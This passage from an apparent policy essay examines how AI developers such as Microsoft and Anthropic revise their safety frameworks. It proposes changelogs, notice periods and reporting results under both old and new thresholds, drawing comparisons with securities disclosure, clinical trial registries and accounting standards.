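| Passage | Section 5, "Updates to this framework" |
| Old text | "Every six months, we will have an explicit discussion" of possible improvements |
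| New text | "At least every twelve months, we will have an explicit discussion" of possible improvements |
| Direction | Weaker: the longest permitted gap between reviews doubles |
| Reason | The EU's code of practice requires an assessment at least every twelve months. We chose to move to that minimum because [Microsoft's reason]. |
| Practical effect | After a review in February 2026, the next is due by February 2027, not August 2026 |
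| Earlier values | Six months since the first version |
| Effective date | [Day] February 2026 |

Two fields contain blanks because Microsoft hasn't published the information. It dates the framework only to the month, so outsiders can't tell which day the new interval began.

The gap in the stated reason is more important. A company that reviews its framework every six months already meets a twelve-month requirement. The regulations allowed Microsoft to wait longer, but that doesn't explain why it wanted to. Microsoft's phrase "to align with regulatory obligations" makes the change sound compulsory, but anyone filling in this form would have noticed the gap.

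Microsoft's line about "update cadence" may also cover a second change, to how soon it publishes revisions. In 2025 it promised to make updates public as it adopted them, "where appropriate". In 2026 it promised to publish material revisions within 30 days of adoption, and wrote that it "may" publish them at once. This tightens the commitment by adding a firm deadline but loosens it by making immediate publication optional. The two changes need separate entries, since one line about "adjusting" can't show the direction of both.

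### Learning or moving the goalposts

With entries like this, readers would know what changed, but they would still have to judge whether the company had learned something or had just made its rule easier to meet. Anthropic addresses the second possibility in its policy, where it writes that it will try to avoid revising its Roadmap goals "in a less ambitious direction simply because we are unable to achieve them". Outsiders can't observe a company's motives, but they can check four things.

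| Question | Suggests learning | Suggests goalpost-moving |
|---|---|---|
| Was a model near the old threshold? | Every model was far below it | The newest model was close to it or past it |
| How soon did a release follow? | Months later | Days or weeks later |
| Does the reason fit this change? | It explains what was wrong with the old rule and why the new one is better | It would fit a change in either direction |
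| Does the company report its newest model under both rules? | Yes | Only under the new one |

Anthropic's first major revision is a useful case because the company had broken some of the rules it later loosened. It finished one round of tests three days late. It also admits on its policy page that in one area of risk it hadn't designed its tests to establish the required safety buffer, and had relied instead on "empirical observations and rough predictions".

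Most of the answers suggest that Anthropic was learning, though the changes look bad at first. Anthropic thought its models were well below the thresholds, admitted the shortfalls itself and gave a specific reason for dropping the buffer. Its wish for more thorough tests was a better reason for the longer testing interval than its lateness, since a three-day delay justifies a few days' grace rather than three extra months.

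The July 2026 change to the threshold for automated AI research is harder to judge. Anthropic was close to the threshold by METR's later calculation, and the change took effect only a week before the date of the models that METR reviewed. But Anthropic explained exactly which case it was excluding and why. In November it announced that it had met the threshold anyway, which would be unlikely if it had moved the threshold to avoid meeting it.

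Companies often learn most about a danger as their models approach it, so changing a threshold when a model is close to it, or close to release, doesn't prove anything by itself. But when a model is close to both, readers should expect a more specific reason for the change and the model's result under both the old and new thresholds.

Companies could make their reasons easier to judge by stating a risk tolerance, the highest probability and severity of harm they will accept. Stelling and colleagues argue that an explicit tolerance gives readers a reference point that makes weaker standards visible. If a company raised a capability threshold but kept its tolerance, it would need evidence that the capability was less dangerous than it had thought. If it raised the tolerance too, it would be admitting to accepting more risk. But all twelve developers scored below 25% on defining their tolerances,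 so for now readers rarely have this reference point.

### A model that crosses only the old threshold

An invented example shows what a result under both rules can reveal. Suppose a company asks untrained volunteers to plan a dangerous laboratory procedure, and experts grade the plans. Among volunteers who have only a search engine, 10% produce a passing plan. Under the old rule, a model crosses the threshold if its users succeed at least twice as often as the search-engine group.

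Three weeks before releasing Model B, the company changes the comparison. A model now crosses the threshold only if its users succeed at least twice as often as users of the company's previous model. The company explains that real attackers already have access to earlier AI.

| Model | Users whose plans pass | Compared with a search engine (old rule) | Compared with the previous model (new rule) |
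|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18% | 1.8 times | Not applied |
| B | 27% | 2.7 times | 1.5 times |
| C, a year later | 40% | 4 times | 1.5 times |

If the company reports only the new result, it can truthfully write that Model B is below the threshold. If it reports both results, readers can see that Model B would have easily crossed the threshold under the rule that applied a month earlier. They can also see the problem with a moving comparison, since Model C doesn't cross the new threshold even though its users are four times as likely to succeed as people with a search engine.

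The company has a point that if anyone can use Model A, comparing Model B with a search engine exaggerates how much Model B adds. But this doesn't explain why the company needs no stronger safeguards when its models together have nearly tripled the success rate. Model A was also close to the old threshold, and the release was close in time to the change, so three of the four answers look bad or incomplete.

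Thirty days' notice would also have changed the outcome, because the old rule would still have applied on release day. The company would have had to add the safeguards, wait nine days or openly make an exception.

A company shouldn't have to run old tests forever. Running them for a year, or for its next two major models, would cover the period when a change is most likely to affect a decision.

### Practice in other fields

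US securities law has a similar rule for codes of ethics, which companies also write for themselves. *§ 229.406 (Item 406) Code of ethics* (eCFR) requires a listed company to disclose whether it has a code for its chief executive and senior finance officers, and to explain why if it doesn't. A company that has a code must file it, post it online or offer free copies.

Item 5.05 of *Form 8-K*, which companies use to report important events to the Securities and Exchange Commission, covers amendments to that code and waivers, which excuse someone from a provision. A company may post the disclosure on its website instead, but must do so within four business days of an amendment, compared with the 30 days California gives AI developers.

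The rule on waivers is the best part to copy. If companies had to disclose waivers from their safety frameworks, xAI would have had to report its exception for a coding model separately, whether or not a watchdog asked.

Central filing would also help researchers. *A thematic analysis of code of ethics disclosures*, by Cullinan, Holowczak and colleagues, covers every Item 5.05 filing from 2004 to 2020, while earlier studies used fewer than 50 observations. Zhu, by contrast, had to search company websites and the Internet Archive, and still couldn't retrieve three known texts. But the filings omit companies that chose to post on their own websites instead, so a rule for AI developers shouldn't offer that choice.

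The comparison fails in other ways. Companies disclose amendments to a code of ethics only after making them. The rule covers only provisions on certain subjects, such as honest conduct and reporting violations. A company that posts its code must keep it online, but the regulation doesn't clearly require the company to keep old versions. A code of ethics also rarely contains anything like a test score, so readers seldom have to work out whether a technical definition has become stricter.

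Clinical trial registries do better at preserving old versions. Researchers register what a trial will measure before they know the results, and ClinicalTrials.gov, the US government's registry, keeps a public history of changes to each entry. Other researchers have used these records to find trials that dropped a planned outcome or promoted a different one without explanation. The registry doesn't prevent such changes, but anyone can show that they happened by comparing the registry entry with the published paper.

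AI developers could copy the independent, dated archive of clinical trial registries, but the rest of the system would be harder to copy. A trial addresses a fixed question and then ends, while a safety framework covers a series of models for years and has to change. A company also tests its models throughout development, so there may be no clear point at which to set thresholds before it knows the results.

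Accounting has the closest equivalent to reporting under both rules. Under the international standard IAS 8, a company that chooses to change an accounting policy must normally restate earlier years as if it had always used the new one. Investors can then tell whether profits rose because the business improved or because the company changed how it counts. Companies apply changes in estimates, however, only from then on. AI developers could similarly distinguish between changing a threshold and improving the test for it, though they would have an incentive to describe every change as a better test.

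Restating a test result is harder than restating a profit, because an accountant can usually recalculate from existing records, while an AI company may never have collected the data that the other rule requires. Anthropic's research threshold is an example. In version 2.2, Anthropic estimated normal progress at about 35x a year, including a factor of 3x from improvements after the main training. Doubling that rate meant fitting two years of progress into one, or roughly 1,000x in a year.

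The illustration in version 3.4 leaves out improvements made after training and uses a slower example, so doubling the rate means only 81x. Anthropic couldn't convert a result from one measure to the other without estimating those improvements, and it called its 3x figure an "informal estimate". In cases like this, it would have to publish a range and the assumptions behind it.

### Costs and objections

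Writing the changelog entries wouldn't take much extra work. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 averaged about 166 words per material change, which is longer than the example entry for Microsoft. Microsoft made 21 changes, so even at 100 words each, its full list would have been about as long as OpenAI's account of its 2025 revision. Testing models under old rules would take much more work, especially if the tests involve human volunteers.

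**A redline without a list of material changes can make important edits hard to find.** Zhu warns that companies might meet a duty to list changes in form only, by marking every edit and leaving readers to find the material ones. A simple remedy is to print the matching changelog entry's number beside each material edit. Leaving an edit unnumbered would then amount to claiming that it changed no commitment, and critics could check that claim.

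**Some thresholds depend on information that a company shouldn't publish.** In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic wrote that it kept a list of weapons-related abilities that would call for stronger safeguards. It considered the list sensitive but planned to share it with government AI safety institutes and others. Anthropic could have shortened that list, and so raised the threshold in practice, without editing the policy.

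A changelog could still have recorded the date of any change to the confidential list, the number of items added or removed, and whether the list had become stricter overall. Anthropic already does something similar for Risk Reports. In version 3.4 of its policy, it promises to disclose every redaction and aims to give a brief reason for each, and it has outside reviewers comment on whether the redactions are reasonable. The same reviewers could confirm whether a confidential change made the list stricter or looser. The public would have to trust them, but that is better than not knowing anything had changed.

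Companies need to revise their safety policies quickly as they learn. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy in the 134 days from 24 February to 8 July 2026. A 30-day notice period would have delayed some of these changes but needn't have reduced their number, because notice periods can overlap. Changes that strengthen a commitment could take effect at once. That would include version 3.2, which gave Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust more power over outside reviews.

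Mixed changes are harder to handle, and they make up more than a sixth of the changes to existing commitments in Zhu's collection. The safest rule is to require notice for all of them except in emergencies, such as when a safeguard turns out to be harmful. A company that uses this exception should have to explain the emergency when it publishes the change.

**The most serious objection is that punishing changes may discourage precise promises.** Microsoft attracted attention because it had promised a review every six months and then changed that to twelve. If it had promised to review the framework "regularly", it could have made the same change without editing the text. Companies that see their rivals criticized for changes like this might decide never to publish a number.

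Reviewers should criticise concealment more than change, as GovAI did when it preferred an open change to a promise that Anthropic wouldn't keep. They also need to mark down vague promises from the start. Otherwise, a company that never commits to anything specific will have a perfect record of keeping its word. Scores like those of Stelling and colleagues can help because they compare the contents of policies, including those that companies have never revised. But if a company could choose between a vague promise and none, only a legal minimum would make it be specific.

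### Gaming the rules

A company could follow all seven rules and still mislead people. It could list hundreds of trivial edits as material, so that a raised threshold was hard to find among them. It could call a weakening a "clarification", or describe only the stricter half of a mixed change. It could give notice of many possible changes and then adopt whichever suited its next model.

Some of these tricks are easy to counter. Companies could list changes to thresholds and required safeguards first, and label the direction of each change only as stronger, weaker, mixed or unclear. Notice of a change could expire if the company hadn't adopted the change within, say, 90 days. It's harder to stop a company from moving the important numbers into internal documents, where no changelog would cover them. The rule would have to treat removing a public number as a weakening, as Zhu's method already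 does in most cases.

Someone outside the company also needs to check the list. Anthropic promises to commission a third-party review roughly once a year of whether it has followed its main procedural commitments. Recording changes is one of its procedures, so the reviewer could compare the changelog with the redline and publish anything missing, without judging whether the changes were wise. In Europe, the AI Office receives every update from the companies that sign the code, and Zhu points out that it could already calculate a silent revision rate for each company.
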